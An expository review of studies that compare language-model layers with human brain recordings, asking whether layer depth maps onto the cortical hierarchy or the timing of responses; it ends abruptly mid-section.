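In *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, Caucheteux and King (2022) scanned 102 people reading isolated Dutch sentences of 9 to 15 words. They predicted brain activity from a hierarchy of three kinds of vector. The lowest came from a convolutional network trained to recognise characters, the next from a transformer's initial word embedding, and the highest from the ninth of the transformer's 12 layers. The character network predicted activity best in V1, with a mean correlation of 0.022. Word embeddings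 reached about 0.05 in temporal and frontal regions, and the ninth layer improved on word embeddings by 0.010 to 0.016 in several regions.

These results run from seeing letters to understanding sentences, but only the last step compares two layers of the same transformer. That comparison does not closely follow the cortical hierarchy. The ninth layer's advantage was smaller in the angular gyrus (0.010) than in the superior temporal gyrus (0.012), although researchers usually place the angular gyrus higher in the hierarchy.

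Caucheteux and King compared all the layers of 36 transformers with 4 to 12 layers each. Brain scores followed an inverted U across layers in every architecture. Layers between half and three quarters of the way through scored 0.011 higher than the output layer and 0.031 higher than the input layer.

Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, found that the most helpful layer was deeper for some brain regions than for others, though by an unusual measure. They first used GPT-2's vector for the current word to predict the fMRI responses of 304 people listening to stories. They then added vectors for a window of seven upcoming words and measured how much the brain score improved. The improvement was greatest, at 23% on average, when the window ended eight words ahead, or about three seconds of speech. When they took the upcoming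 words' vectors from different layers, the layer that helped most was 2.5 layers deeper for the angular gyrus than for Heschl's gyrus in early auditory cortex.

With so many listeners, this difference is highly reliable, but its meaning is less clear. Caucheteux and colleagues interpret it as evidence that higher regions predict more abstract content further ahead. But GPT-2's vector for a word eight positions later also draws on the current word and everything before it, so adding the vector could give the regression a fuller description of the same passage. In either case, the measure shows which layer adds most to a prediction that already uses layer 8, which may not be the layer that best predicts the region on its own.

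In *Causal Graph in Language Model Rediscovers Cortical Hierarchy in Human Narrative Processing*, He and Toyoizumi (2023) compared layers of OPT-125m, a small 12-layer language model, using fMRI recordings from a public collection of 345 story listeners. The average correlation across the cortex was 0.027 for layer 1, 0.035 for layer 5, 0.043 for layer 9 and 0.040 for layer 12. The largest gains from layer 1 to layer 9 were in higher-order regions. Auditory areas gained much less because layer 1 already predicted them well.

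The auditory areas did not lose accuracy in the deeper layer, which weakens the apparent match between layer order and the cortical hierarchy. He and Toyoizumi conclude that layer 9 contains the information needed to predict both lower and higher regions.

### Why a middle-layer peak is not an order match

These studies describe three different patterns, and summaries often treat them as one. Invented brain scores for two regions show the difference:

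| Pattern | Region | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same peak, similar curves | Auditory cortex | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| | Angular gyrus | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Same peak, unequal gains | Auditory cortex | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| | Angular gyrus | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Different peaks | Auditory cortex | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| | Angular gyrus | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Only regions that peak at different layers would support a strict order match. With unequal gains, subtracting layer 1's prediction score from layer 6's gives 0.01 for auditory cortex and 0.04 for the angular gyrus. The resulting map would look like a cortical hierarchy even though both regions peak at the same layer. He and Toyoizumi's results are close to this pattern. Unequal gains suggest that higher-order regions depend more on what the later layers add, but they do not show that early layers resemble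 auditory cortex more than later layers do.

Caucheteux and King found the inverted U in scores averaged over the brain, so it fits any of the three patterns. Other studies have found a similar peak in much larger models. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (Lei, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models on brain recordings of Mandarin speakers listening to *The Little Prince*. Most of the models predicted brain activity best from their intermediate layers.

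He and Toyoizumi's main analysis found the cortical order within a single layer. They reduced the embeddings of layer 9 to 20 components, disturbed layer 4 with random noise and counted how many of layer 4's components affected each one in layer 9. Components with more incoming influences were better at predicting activity in regions where it changes slowly, a common sign of higher-order cortex. The correlation with each region's timescale was 0.54 across 44 regions. It was 0.47 for GPT-2, but only 0.23 and not significant for the larger OPT-350m. Sorting the components by how slowly they change also reproduced the cortical order, so a match in speed may explain much of the result, as with the look-back distance of heads.

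### *The Little Prince* in three languages

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, by Yang, He and colleagues, tests which model layers best predict activity across the whole brain. It uses fMRI recordings of 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers, who each listened to about an hour and a half of *The Little Prince* in their own language. Testing three languages is useful because a real match between layer depth and cortex should appear in all three groups.

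Yang and colleagues averaged the signal within each of 400 cortical and 16 subcortical parcels. Their main model was multilingual BERT, which has 12 layers and handles all three languages. For each word, the model received only the current sentence, which averaged about 15 words. The researchers fitted a separate encoding model for each layer, person and parcel, training it on eight of the nine recording sessions and testing it on the remaining one.

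The researchers first tested whether any two layers differed in how well they predicted a parcel's responses. Suppose layer 9 scores 0.01 higher than layer 3 on average. If the two layers were interchangeable, each listener's difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The researchers flipped the signs at random many times and checked how often the average difference was at least as large as the real one. They repeated this for all 66 pairs of layers and all 416 parcels. Most pairs showed no significant difference in most parcels. In Mandarin, the middle layers differed from the last few in a small group of parcels, but this pattern did not recur in the other languages.

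The researchers compared how each layer's embeddings arranged the same words relative to one another, and found that layers became less alike the further apart they were. The brain scores nevertheless stayed nearly the same across layers.

Results were more mixed for English recordings with two other models. In GPT-2, 61 of the 66 pairs of layers showed no difference in any parcel, and the other five each differed in only one. Even those five differences could be due to chance, because the tests were corrected for the number of parcels within each comparison but not for the number of comparisons. About three of the 66 pairs would therefore be expected to show a false positive.

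In Mistral-7B, a larger model with 32 layers, about a quarter of the 496 layer pairs differed in at least one parcel, many more than the 25 or so expected by chance. Layers 1 and 14 differed most, in 58 parcels (14%). Depth therefore makes a difference in some models, mainly in some regions, but Yang and colleagues found no simple progression from sensory to higher-order cortex in either model.

### Preferred layers without a common map

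Yang and colleagues also mapped which layer best predicted each parcel. The parcels best predicted by early layers were in the posterior superior temporal gyrus for Mandarin, in frontal regions for English and in occipital regions for French. If layer order matched the cortical hierarchy, early layers would best predict regions near auditory cortex. The Mandarin result partly fits this pattern, the English result is nearly the opposite, and the French result involves visual cortex even though participants were only listening.

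To check whether these maps were reliable, the researchers resampled the participants with replacement 5,000 times for each language. The layer preferred most often across these samples matched the original preferred layer in 92.1% of parcels for English, 88.5% for Mandarin and 91.3% for French.

These percentages are less reassuring than they sound. A parcel counts as a match if its original best layer wins more often than any other layer in the new samples. If that was layer 4, the parcel would match even if layer 4 won in only 20% of the new samples, as long as every other layer won less often. The original best layer also has an advantage because the new samples come from the original participants. When 12 layers have almost equal scores, a small amount of noise can change which one scores highest.

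The researchers then measured each parcel's stability as the share of samples in which its most frequent best layer predicted best. Stability was essentially uncorrelated between languages (r = 0.001 to 0.022), so a parcel's having a clear preference in one language did not predict whether it had one in another. We would expect this if most preferences were due to chance in the sampling. However, two languages could share the same preferred layers and still differ in how stable each parcel's preference was. Correlating the three maps of preferred layers would test the common order more directly.

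### A stable ranking of brain networks

The third test grouped the cortical parcels into Yeo and colleagues' seven networks. The ranking of the networks stayed largely the same from layer to layer, and in English the default mode network ranked first at all 12 layers. If deeper layers matched higher-order networks, the default mode network should have risen relative to the sensory networks as depth increased.

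| Network | Highest mean score reported | English, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Default mode | 0.038 | 0.026 |
| Ventral attention | 0.026 | 0.010 |
| Limbic | 0.025 | 0.006 |
| Visual | 0.019 | 0.013 |
| Somatomotor | 0.019 | 0.009 |
| Dorsal attention | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Frontoparietal | Not given | 0.015 |

Both early and late layers of language models predict activity in the default mode network better than in the sensory networks during a story. Someone who looked only at a deep layer could easily mistake this for evidence that deep layers in particular match higher-order cortex.

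A stable ranking does not completely rule out an effect of depth, because the gap between two networks can widen without changing their order. Averaging by network could also hide a difference in preferred layer between auditory cortex and the default mode network, because the somatomotor network includes auditory cortex, the region that matters most for the sensory end of the hierarchy. Yang and colleagues found their highest scores in primary auditory cortex, yet the somatomotor network as a whole scored poorly, presumably because most of it deals with touch and movement.

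The scores are also very small. A correlation of 0.038 corresponds to about 0.14% of the variance in the measured signal, and 0.019 to about 0.04%. Low correlations are normal when researchers predict single recordings from individual people. The ninth layer in Caucheteux and King's study averaged 0.048, but their estimated noise ceiling was 0.060. Without a similar ceiling for *The Little Prince*, it is hard to tell how close 0.038 is to the best possible score. The choice of analysis can also change the scores substantially. Chen and Sivakumar reported correlations above 0.4 in language regions for 49 English listeners to the same book.

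### How much the negative result can rule out

With scores this low, a real difference between layers could easily go undetected. To allow for the delay in the blood response, Yang and colleagues tried both a standard response curve and a set of separate delays like the one Kumar and colleagues used. The average score was nearly twice as high with the standard curve (0.0141 versus 0.0076), yet the difference was significant in only 46 of the 416 parcels. The failure to find differences between layers is therefore weak evidence that the layers are equivalent.

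The limited context is another concern, because fifteen words last about six seconds, far less than the paragraph-length context associated with the default mode network. Deep layers cannot show an advantage in connecting sentences if the model never receives more than one sentence at a time. The three-language study therefore provides little evidence about an order based on long spans of context, but it is a fairer test of one based on the abstraction of individual words and phrases.

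Averaging within parcels could also hide an order, because it blends the interleaved groups of neurons that Regev and colleagues found. Yang and colleagues point out that *The Little Prince* has simple grammar and a mostly linear plot, which may leave deep layers with little to add. The slowness of fMRI could also obscure an order in time, which several studies with electrodes on the brain report.

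For these reasons, the study is better evidence against a strong correspondence than against a weak one. If each successive layer of BERT matched a successive stage of the cortex, three groups of listeners should have produced roughly similar maps. But the study could have missed a modest difference between BERT's early and middle layers if it was limited to a few regions, and the Mistral result suggests that larger models may have such a difference.

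### Static and contextual word vectors

Yang and colleagues suggest that brain scores are similar across layers because later layers preserve much of what BERT's initial embeddings contain, including the general meaning of each word. If word meaning accounts for most of the score, every layer will predict brain responses about equally well.

Yang and colleagues compared BERT with FastText, which gives each word a fixed vector of 300 numbers. The average English brain scores were 0.0197 for FastText, 0.0157 for BERT's initial embeddings and 0.0141 for its last layer. BERT's last layer therefore scored lower on average than its initial embeddings, although the researchers write in their discussion that it did better. No individual parcel showed a significant difference between the two.

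This disagrees with earlier work by Jain and Huth and by Caucheteux and King, which found an advantage for contextual vectors. The short context can explain only part of the disagreement, because Caucheteux and King's participants also read single sentences of up to 15 words. The choice of layer probably explains some more, since Yang and colleagues compared FastText with BERT's last layer, while Caucheteux and King drew on middle layers. But even the output layers of Caucheteux and King's transformers scored about 0.020 higher than the input layers. Differences in the language models, the task (reading or listening) and the text could account for the rest.

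A lower score does not mean that context adds nothing. Yang and colleagues also fitted a joint encoding model to BERT's initial embeddings and last layer together. The variance that only the last layer can explain is

$$U_{12}=R^{2}_{\text{joint}}-R^{2}_{0}$$

where $R^2_0$ is the share of variance that the initial embeddings explain alone. This value was significantly above zero in 46 parcels. The equivalent value for the initial embeddings was not significantly positive in any parcel. The last layer therefore contains some information about brain activity that the initial embeddings lack, while the reverse may not be true. The 46 parcels did not, however, concentrate in the regions usually associated with context.

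In *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, Kolling and Toneva (2026) described each content word in a set of stories with 65 ratings of its meaning, such as how strongly it relates to colour, time, fear or the human body. Language models produced the ratings from 10 tokens of context, and the researchers who developed the method had checked them against human judgements. Kolling and Toneva then predicted seven listeners' brain activity from these ratings, from layer 15 of the 32-layer LLaMA2-7B, and from both together.

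The LLaMA2-7B layer explained 3.9% of the variance, the 65 ratings explained 2.8%, and the two combined explained 3.9%. The variance that both can explain is the sum of the separate values minus the joint value, or 3.9 + 2.8 − 3.9 = 2.8%. The ratings, a short list of understandable properties, therefore account for 71% of what the layer explains, even though LLaMA2-7B had at least 256 words of context.

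This supports the idea that a word's meaning in its immediate context contributes a great deal to brain scores. Kolling and Toneva tested only one layer, so their result does not show that the same information dominates at every depth. Repeating the analysis across all 32 layers would show whether the shared part stays constant while the rest changes.

### Surprisal and the middle-layer peak

If word meaning is available throughout a model, it can't by itself explain why brain scores peak in the middle layers. One proposed explanation is that both the brain and language models predict upcoming words. A layer's surprisal measures how badly it predicts them, and equals $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability assigned to the word that occurs. A probability of 0.5 gives a surprisal of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. If prediction explained the match, the layers with the lowest surprisal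 should have the highest brain scores.

Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, found that surprisal in six language models from the OPT and Pythia families kept falling until the last layer, while brain scores peaked between 40% and 70% of the way through the layers. Yang and colleagues likewise found that surprisal in BERT fell steadily and then dropped sharply at the end, a pattern that did not match the brain scores.

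This seems to conflict with Caucheteux and King's conclusion that brain scores depend mainly on how well a model predicts words. In their data, prediction accuracy and fMRI scores had a correlation of 0.57. But they compared different models at different stages of training. Training a model to predict words may give its middle layers useful information about language, even though other layers make the final prediction. The fMRI scores also peaked in models that predicted 32% of words correctly and were lower in the most accurate models, which reached 46%.

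### Intrinsic dimension

Cheng and colleagues propose that a layer's intrinsic dimension explains its brain score better. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which a set of vectors varies. A crumpled sheet of paper occupies three-dimensional space, but two numbers are enough to specify any point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is two. Similarly, embeddings with 768 numbers may vary in only a few dozen independent ways.

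Researchers can estimate this from the distances between neighbouring vectors. For each vector, let $\mu$ be the distance to its second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its nearest. In a space with few dimensions, the second neighbour is often much further away than the first. In a space with many dimensions, the two distances are usually similar. If the vectors are spread evenly at this small scale, the ratio has the distribution

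$$f(\mu)=\frac{d}{\mu^{\,d+1}}$$

where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension. The value of $d$ that makes the observed ratios most likely is

$$\hat{d}=\frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\mu_i}$$

for $N$ vectors. If the average of $\ln\mu$ is 0.1, so that the second neighbour is typically about 10% further away, the estimate is 10. If the average is 0.05, the estimate is 20. Yang and colleagues used this method. Cheng and colleagues used a generalisation that compares more distant neighbours, which makes the estimate less sensitive to noise at very small scales.

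Cheng and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension in language models rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell. The peak was usually within one layer of the highest brain score. Across the layers of all six models, the rank correlation between intrinsic dimension and fMRI scores was 0.88, or 0.72 with three speech models added. When they used both surprisal and intrinsic dimension to predict a layer's fMRI score, surprisal contributed almost nothing.

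The correlations may overstate how much evidence there is. Neighbouring layers are alike, so a 24-layer model provides far fewer than 24 independent observations, and any property that rises and then falls with depth would show a high correlation. Changes during training give better evidence. In Pythia-6.9B, the peak in intrinsic dimension moved between layers during training and eventually settled at the layer with the highest fMRI score, a movement that a coincidence of layer number would not explain.

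High intrinsic dimension alone does not make representations good predictors of fMRI responses. When Cheng and colleagues increased the intrinsic dimension of random vectors for the same words, the fMRI score levelled off at about 0.04, while trained models with lower dimension scored above 0.1. They conclude that high intrinsic dimension results from a layer building up many abstract features of language. Consistent with this, probes extracted information about meaning most easily near the peak.

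*Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) explains why brain scores fall after their peak by proposing two phases, in which a model first builds up a rich description of the text and then narrows it down to the next token. In OPT-1.3B, the brain score peaked at layer 17 of 24, the same layer where surprisal began to drop sharply. This fits the stages that Lad and colleagues described in other models, and is a further reason to expect the default mode network to match layers before the last ones.

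### Why the two studies disagree

Yang and colleagues found no such relation in multilingual BERT, where intrinsic dimension peaked at layer 10 of 12 and did not follow the brain scores. They call the curve of brain scores U-shaped, but they probably mean an inverted U, because they refer to the superior performance of the middle layers and say that the curve agrees with earlier studies that found a middle-layer peak.

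The two studies differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Cheng and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | OPT and Pythia, which predict the next token | Multilingual BERT, which predicts masked words |
| fMRI data | 3 people, about 20 hours each | 112 people, about an hour and a half each |
| Context for the brain comparison | At least 256 tokens | One sentence, about 15 words |
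| Text used to measure dimension | 10,000 random passages of 20 words | Up to 8,000 tokens per language from the story |
| Method for surprisal | A separate learned map for each layer | The model's final prediction step applied to every layer |

The choice of text could matter. Cheng and colleagues measured dimension on general text because they wanted to know how a layer processes language overall. Dimension measured on one children's story may depend more on that story's vocabulary. In Yang and colleagues' study, the method for calculating surprisal also favours the last layer, because BERT's prediction step was trained only on that layer's embeddings.

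The simplest explanation may be that brain scores are nearly flat across layers. If 12 layers predict brain activity about equally well, the small differences between them are mostly noise, and no property of the layers can track them closely. Cheng and colleagues had much more data from each person, which makes small differences between layers easier to measure. Testing OPT and Pythia on the three-language recordings, with long context, would show whether the models or the brain data are responsible.

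Cheng and colleagues found one regional exception to the middle-layer pattern. OPT-1.3B predicted voxels near primary auditory cortex fairly well, with correlations above 0.2, but prediction scores there did not rise with intrinsic dimension as they did in most other well-predicted voxels. This agrees with He and Toyoizumi's finding that layer 1 already predicts auditory areas well. The exception separates auditory cortex from the regions beyond it, which is a much coarser order than a match between successive layers and successive stages of the cortex.

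## Layer order and the timing of brain responses

The fMRI study *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* found no common order of layers across the cortex, but layer order could still show up in the timing of brain responses. If the brain processes a word in steps like a transformer's, shallow layers should best predict activity soon after the word begins, and deep layers should best predict later activity. Deeper layers should also do best at sites further from auditory cortex, where speech first reaches the cortex.

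fMRI is too slow to show an order in time, because the differences at issue are about half a second at most. Studies that use electrodes on the brain or magnetoencephalography (MEG) do report one. It is harder to say what causes it, because activity late after a word also reflects more context and often the next word.

### Timing within language regions

In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) used electrocorticography to record brain activity in nine epilepsy patients as they listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. They predicted this activity from the 48-layer GPT2-XL and replicated the main results with Llama 2.

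They reduced each layer's embeddings to 50 numbers and fitted a separate regression for every electrode at 161 lags, from two seconds before a word's onset to two seconds after it. Averaging over the electrodes in a region gave each layer a curve of brain score against time. If $r_\ell(\tau)$ is the score of layer $\ell$ at lag $\tau$, the layer's best lag and the lag-layer correlation are

$$\hat{\tau}_\ell=\arg\max_{\tau}\,r_\ell(\tau),\qquad \rho=\text{corr}\left(\ell,\hat{\tau}_\ell\right)$$

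If layers 5, 25 and 45 have best lags of 50, 150 and 250 milliseconds, the correlation between layer number and lag is 1. It would also be 1 if the lags were 50, 75 and 100 milliseconds. A high correlation therefore shows that the layers peak in order, but not how far apart the peaks are.

In the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, the correlation was 0.85 for the 1,709 words that GPT2-XL predicted correctly. Goldstein and colleagues also analysed 1,808 words that were not among the model's top five guesses. The rank correlations for both sets differ considerably between regions:

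| Region | Electrodes | Predicted words | Unpredicted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus | 28 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | 46 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

The order does not appear in the middle superior temporal gyrus, the region closest to early auditory cortex. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that this region responds to speech sounds, which a text model does not represent. The best lags were most spread out in the temporal pole, where layer 1 peaked about 100 milliseconds before word onset and layer 48 about 400 milliseconds after it.

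In the inferior frontal gyrus, all 48 layers match the same piece of cortex at different times, which is different from successive layers matching successive regions. Two subdivisions of Broca's area, BA44 and BA45, had almost identical average best lags (155 and 152 milliseconds). Goldstein and colleagues therefore suggest that a recurrent network, which reuses the same units from one moment to the next, may resemble a language area better than a stack of layers does.

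They also tested a traditional linguistic hierarchy of phonemes, word parts, syntax and meaning, and found no significant order in time. But with only four levels, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant in a two-sided test, which is a much higher threshold than for the 48 layers.

### From the previous word to the current one

Goldstein and colleagues' result is harder to interpret because of how they extracted the embeddings. Listeners cannot know a word before they hear it, so the researchers used the model's output at the previous word. In "They hatch the secret plan", the vector for "plan" comes from the position of "secret". The first layer at that position mostly represents "secret", while the last layers help predict "plan", so the layers differ in which word they relate to as well as in depth.

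The podcast averages one word every 360 milliseconds. Suppose the temporal pole responds to every word 300 milliseconds after it begins. A layer that describes the previous word would then best match brain activity about 60 milliseconds before the current word begins, and a layer that describes the current word would do so 300 milliseconds after it begins. That gap of 360 milliseconds is most of the 500 or so that Goldstein and colleagues measured, even though this example assumes no sequence of processing steps in the brain. The calculation is rough because words vary in length, but it shows how large the effect could be.

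Goldstein and colleagues tested one version of this explanation. They built 46 artificial layers by blending the first and last layers' embeddings in gradually changing proportions, and repeated this 10,000 times. The real layers had significantly higher lag-layer correlations than the artificial ones (p < 0.01), so a straight-line change from the first layer to the last does not explain the result. The control does not exclude a transition from the previous word to the current one that does not follow a straight line.

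Unpredicted words provide another check, because the last layer holds a wrong guess and should contain less information about the word the patient actually heard. The order in the inferior frontal gyrus was just as strong for these words, which is hard to explain by a shift between words alone. In the anterior superior temporal gyrus the order disappeared, as expected from such a shift. The frontal result is still not conclusive, because a wrong guess can share its grammar or topic with the right word.

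Peaks before word onset are also hard to interpret, because they can arise from relationships between neighbouring words even if the brain does not anticipate the next word. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, an earlier analysis of the same podcast, used word vectors to predict brain activity up to 800 milliseconds before the word began, which seemed to show anticipation. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, applied the same method to the sound of the speech. A word's vector still predicted the sound that came before it, even though a recording cannot anticipate words. The effect persisted after they removed repeated word pairs, and also after they removed from each vector everything that could be predicted linearly from the preceding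 word.

Antonello (2026), in the commentary *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, calls this route to apparent prediction a "mirage". Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge that their early peaks could reflect either prediction or leftover context. Schönmann and colleagues did not compare layers, but their control would be a good way to test the lag-layer correlation. If the podcast's sound produced the same order of layers as the inferior frontal gyrus, the relations between neighbouring words would be enough to explain that order.

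### Distance from auditory cortex

An earlier study, *Contextual Feature Extraction Hierarchies Converge in Large Language Models and the Brain* (Mischler, Li and colleagues, 2024), looked for a spatial order in brain responses. The researchers recorded eight epilepsy patients listening to 20–30 minutes of speech and analysed 707 electrodes that responded to it. They compared 12 language models of about 7 billion parameters, including Galactica, Pythia, Falcon, LLaMA and Mistral. Their main analysis used the average activity in a 100-millisecond window around the middle of each word, so it doesn't compare the timing of responses.

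They measured an electrode's position in the hierarchy as its straight-line distance from the posteromedial part of Heschl's gyrus, a landmark for primary auditory cortex. The preferred layer generally became deeper with distance. To compare models, they grouped electrodes into 10-millimetre bands, rescaled each electrode's scores to run from 0 to 1 across layers, and averaged them within each band. They then calculated the centre of mass of the scores:

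$$c_b=\frac{\sum_{\ell}\ell\,s_{b,\ell}}{\sum_{\ell}s_{b,\ell}}$$

where $s_{b,\ell}$ is the average score of layer $\ell$ in band $b$. The correlation between $c_b$ and distance is the model's hierarchy alignment. Because the centre of mass uses every layer, one noisy peak affects it less than it would affect a preferred layer. However, two bands that both peak at layer 12 can have different centres of mass if scores fall off more slowly after the peak in one of them.

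Models that did better on tests of reading comprehension and common sense had higher hierarchy alignment (r = 0.79 across the 12 models). The correlation rose to 0.89 when Mischler and colleagues ranked electrodes by how late they responded instead of by distance. The better models also reached their highest brain scores in earlier layers (r = −0.81). Some of the models, such as LLaMA and LLaMA 2, are closely related, so the effective sample size is smaller than 12.

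The researchers then limited the models to the most recent 1 to 100 tokens. Models that performed better on tests had significantly better hierarchy alignment only with 50 tokens or more. This does not show that a model needs 50 tokens to match the order at all. Adding context also improved brain scores more in the inferior frontal gyrus than in Heschl's gyrus and the superior temporal gyrus, which fits the idea that areas further from sensory input use longer context.

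In *Open reviews* (2024), Nastase calls straight-line distance a coarse measure of depth. Posterior temporal and inferior frontal sites can be far apart even though a large fibre bundle connects them closely. A narrow window around each word may also miss responses that peak 300 to 400 milliseconds after onset, and averaging electrodes into bands probably inflates correlations by removing scatter. The analysis of response times does not depend on distance, so it partly addresses the first objection, but it does not resolve the one about averaging.

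### The best layer moves as models grow

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, show that the match between a particular layer and a particular brain region does not carry over from one model to another. It should carry over if that layer corresponded to that region. They compared four families of models with 82 million to 70 billion parameters, focusing on the GPT-Neo family, whose models differ in size but were trained on the same text. Their recordings use the same podcast as Goldstein and colleagues' study and a similar selection of 160 electrodes, so the two studies are not independent.

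In the smallest GPT-Neo model, with 125 million parameters, brain scores peaked about three quarters of the way through the network, around layer 9 of 12. In the largest, with 20 billion, scores for most electrodes peaked in the first quarter, within the first 11 of 44 layers. The peaks are therefore at fairly similar depths when counted from the input. Hong and colleagues conclude that larger models need no more layers than smaller ones to build the representations that best match the brain. The extra layers may specialise in predicting the next token or contribute little.

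Relative depth therefore does not map onto brain regions in a fixed way. A rule such as "Broca's area matches the layer at 75% of depth" might work for a small model but be badly wrong for a large one. Studies that compare different models at the same percentage of depth may be comparing different stages of processing.

The order of regions also becomes less clear as models get larger. In the smallest model, activity at electrodes in the superior temporal gyrus best matched earlier layers, and activity at those in the inferior frontal gyrus best matched later ones. The 1.3-billion-parameter model showed a similar trend and the 2.7-billion model showed part of it, but the 20-billion model did not show it across all electrodes.

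Hong and colleagues found an order across regions in the largest model when they kept only the electrodes whose best layer was in the first half of the model. The average best layer for these electrodes ranged from 22% of total depth in the middle superior temporal gyrus to 37% in BA44. The anterior superior temporal gyrus, BA45 and the temporal pole were all close to 30%. The standard deviations within regions were 11 to 18 percentage points, so the regions overlap considerably. The order is also weaker evidence than one found in all electrodes, because it appears only after the others are excluded.

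Each region peaked at about the same time regardless of model size. With the smallest model, the middle superior temporal gyrus peaked 25 milliseconds before word onset, the anterior part 225 milliseconds after it, and the temporal pole and Broca's area at about 350 milliseconds. The largest model gave a similar sequence. This is evidence that the regions respond in order, but not that the layers follow the same order, because Hong and colleagues first selected the best layer for each electrode.

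### Magnetoencephalography

Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, tested whether the order of a model's layers matches the timing of brain responses in healthy listeners. They used 22 models and MEG recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. They predicted each layer's vectors from the signal across all sensors at each moment, the reverse of the usual direction. A layer's peak time was the average of the times at which its prediction score was at least 95% of its maximum. Their "temporal score" is the correlation between peak time and layer depth, across nine layers spaced from 10% to 90% of the way through the model.

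Averaged over nine models, the peak times had a correlation of 0.99 with layer depth. Averaging removes each model's irregularities, so this number describes a smooth average trend, not a near-perfect match between one model and one brain. The lowest correlation for any of the nine was still high, at 0.85 for GPT2-XL. The order also appeared in Mamba, which has no attention heads, so it does not depend on the transformer's particular design.

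Size and context made a large difference:

| Model | Condition | Temporal score |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million parameters | 0.44 (not significant) |
| Pythia | 12 billion parameters | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | One word of input | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 1,000 words of input | 0.93 |

Most of the gain from context came within the first 50 words. BERT and RoBERTa, which also use later words, predicted brain responses about as well as the other models, but their temporal scores were much lower and not significant.

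Hong and colleagues found that the order of regions fades in larger models. This seems to conflict with the effect of model size on timing, but both can be true because their finding concerns where in the brain each layer fits best, not when. Both results would appear if a large model's layers all matched the same few regions, one after another. This is hard to check with MEG, which locates activity poorly.

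### Human response times

*Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) compares models with human behaviour rather than brain recordings. It tests whether questions whose answers emerge in later layers are also harder for people. The study covers 18 language models and two vision transformers in six domains, including recalling capital cities, classifying animals and judging logical arguments.

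Some questions had a tempting wrong answer. The capital of Illinois is Springfield, but Chicago is much better known. At every layer, the researchers applied the model's final prediction step to the embedding and compared the two answers:

$$\Delta_\ell=\log p_\ell(\text{Springfield})-\log p_\ell(\text{Chicago})$$

On questions like this, OLMo-2 13B tended to favour the larger city in its middle layers and the capital at the end. The smallest GPT-2 favoured the larger city throughout, and Llama-3.1 405B favoured the capital throughout. Hu and colleagues used such curves to calculate measures such as the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead and the size of any switch between answers.

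They then used these measures to predict people's accuracy, response times, typing corrections and mouse movements. Many of the measures improved on predictions from the final layer alone and from a single middle layer. The way a model's answer develops across layers therefore contains information about difficulty that the final answer lacks. Larger models were not always better predictors, and they were worse for classifying animals.

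This is evidence that some of the same questions are difficult for both models and people. It does not show that a given layer corresponds to a given moment in human thought, and Hu and colleagues explicitly do not try to link the two. A common cause would be enough to explain the shared difficulty, such as Chicago appearing far more often than Springfield in both the text models are trained on and what people hear. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kuribayashi and colleagues that comes closer to linking layers with timing. Predictions from early layers corresponded better to fast measures of reading, such as how long the eyes rest on a word, and predictions from later layers corresponded better to slower ones, such as the N400, a brain response that occurs about 400 milliseconds after a word.

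### A shared sequence or shared context

Raugel and colleagues found that the temporal score does not stay high across all input lengths and models, even though BERT and Llama both run their layers in a fixed order, whether the input is one word or a thousand. If running in sequence were enough to produce the match in timing, the score should stay high in all these cases. The result therefore suggests that the content of the layers matters more than their running in sequence. It is not decisive, because deep layers may have little to do when the input is a single word.

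Context is the obvious candidate to explain why deeper layers peak later. Deep layers tend to carry more context than shallow ones, and the brain has had more time to combine a word with its context 400 milliseconds after onset than at 100 milliseconds. The context of a story also changes little from one word to the next, so brain activity well after a word can still help to predict a deep layer's vector. This would extend the layer's curve to later times and give it a later average peak time in Raugel and colleagues' measure.

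In *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading*, Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026) found that layer depth can separate words from context without any difference in timing. One person read about 250,000 words, shown one at a time, while 19 scalp electrodes recorded electroencephalography (EEG). For each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers trained a decoder to identify the word by matching half a second of EEG to that layer's vectors.

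Marquardt and colleagues' decoder was best at telling a word from others in the same passage with layer 1, at 11.8 percentage points above chance, and this fell to 7.6 points at the last layer. To measure how well the decoder tracked the passage, they replaced its output for each word with its output for another word from the same recording run. This score rose with depth, from 1.0 to 7.2 points, and further controls indicated that most of it reflected the text rather than peculiarities of the recording session. Every layer used the same half-second window, so a single stretch of brain activity contained both kinds of information. However, the researchers did not divide the window into shorter pieces, so one kind could still come before the other within it.

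The studies exclude several simpler explanations, but not this one:

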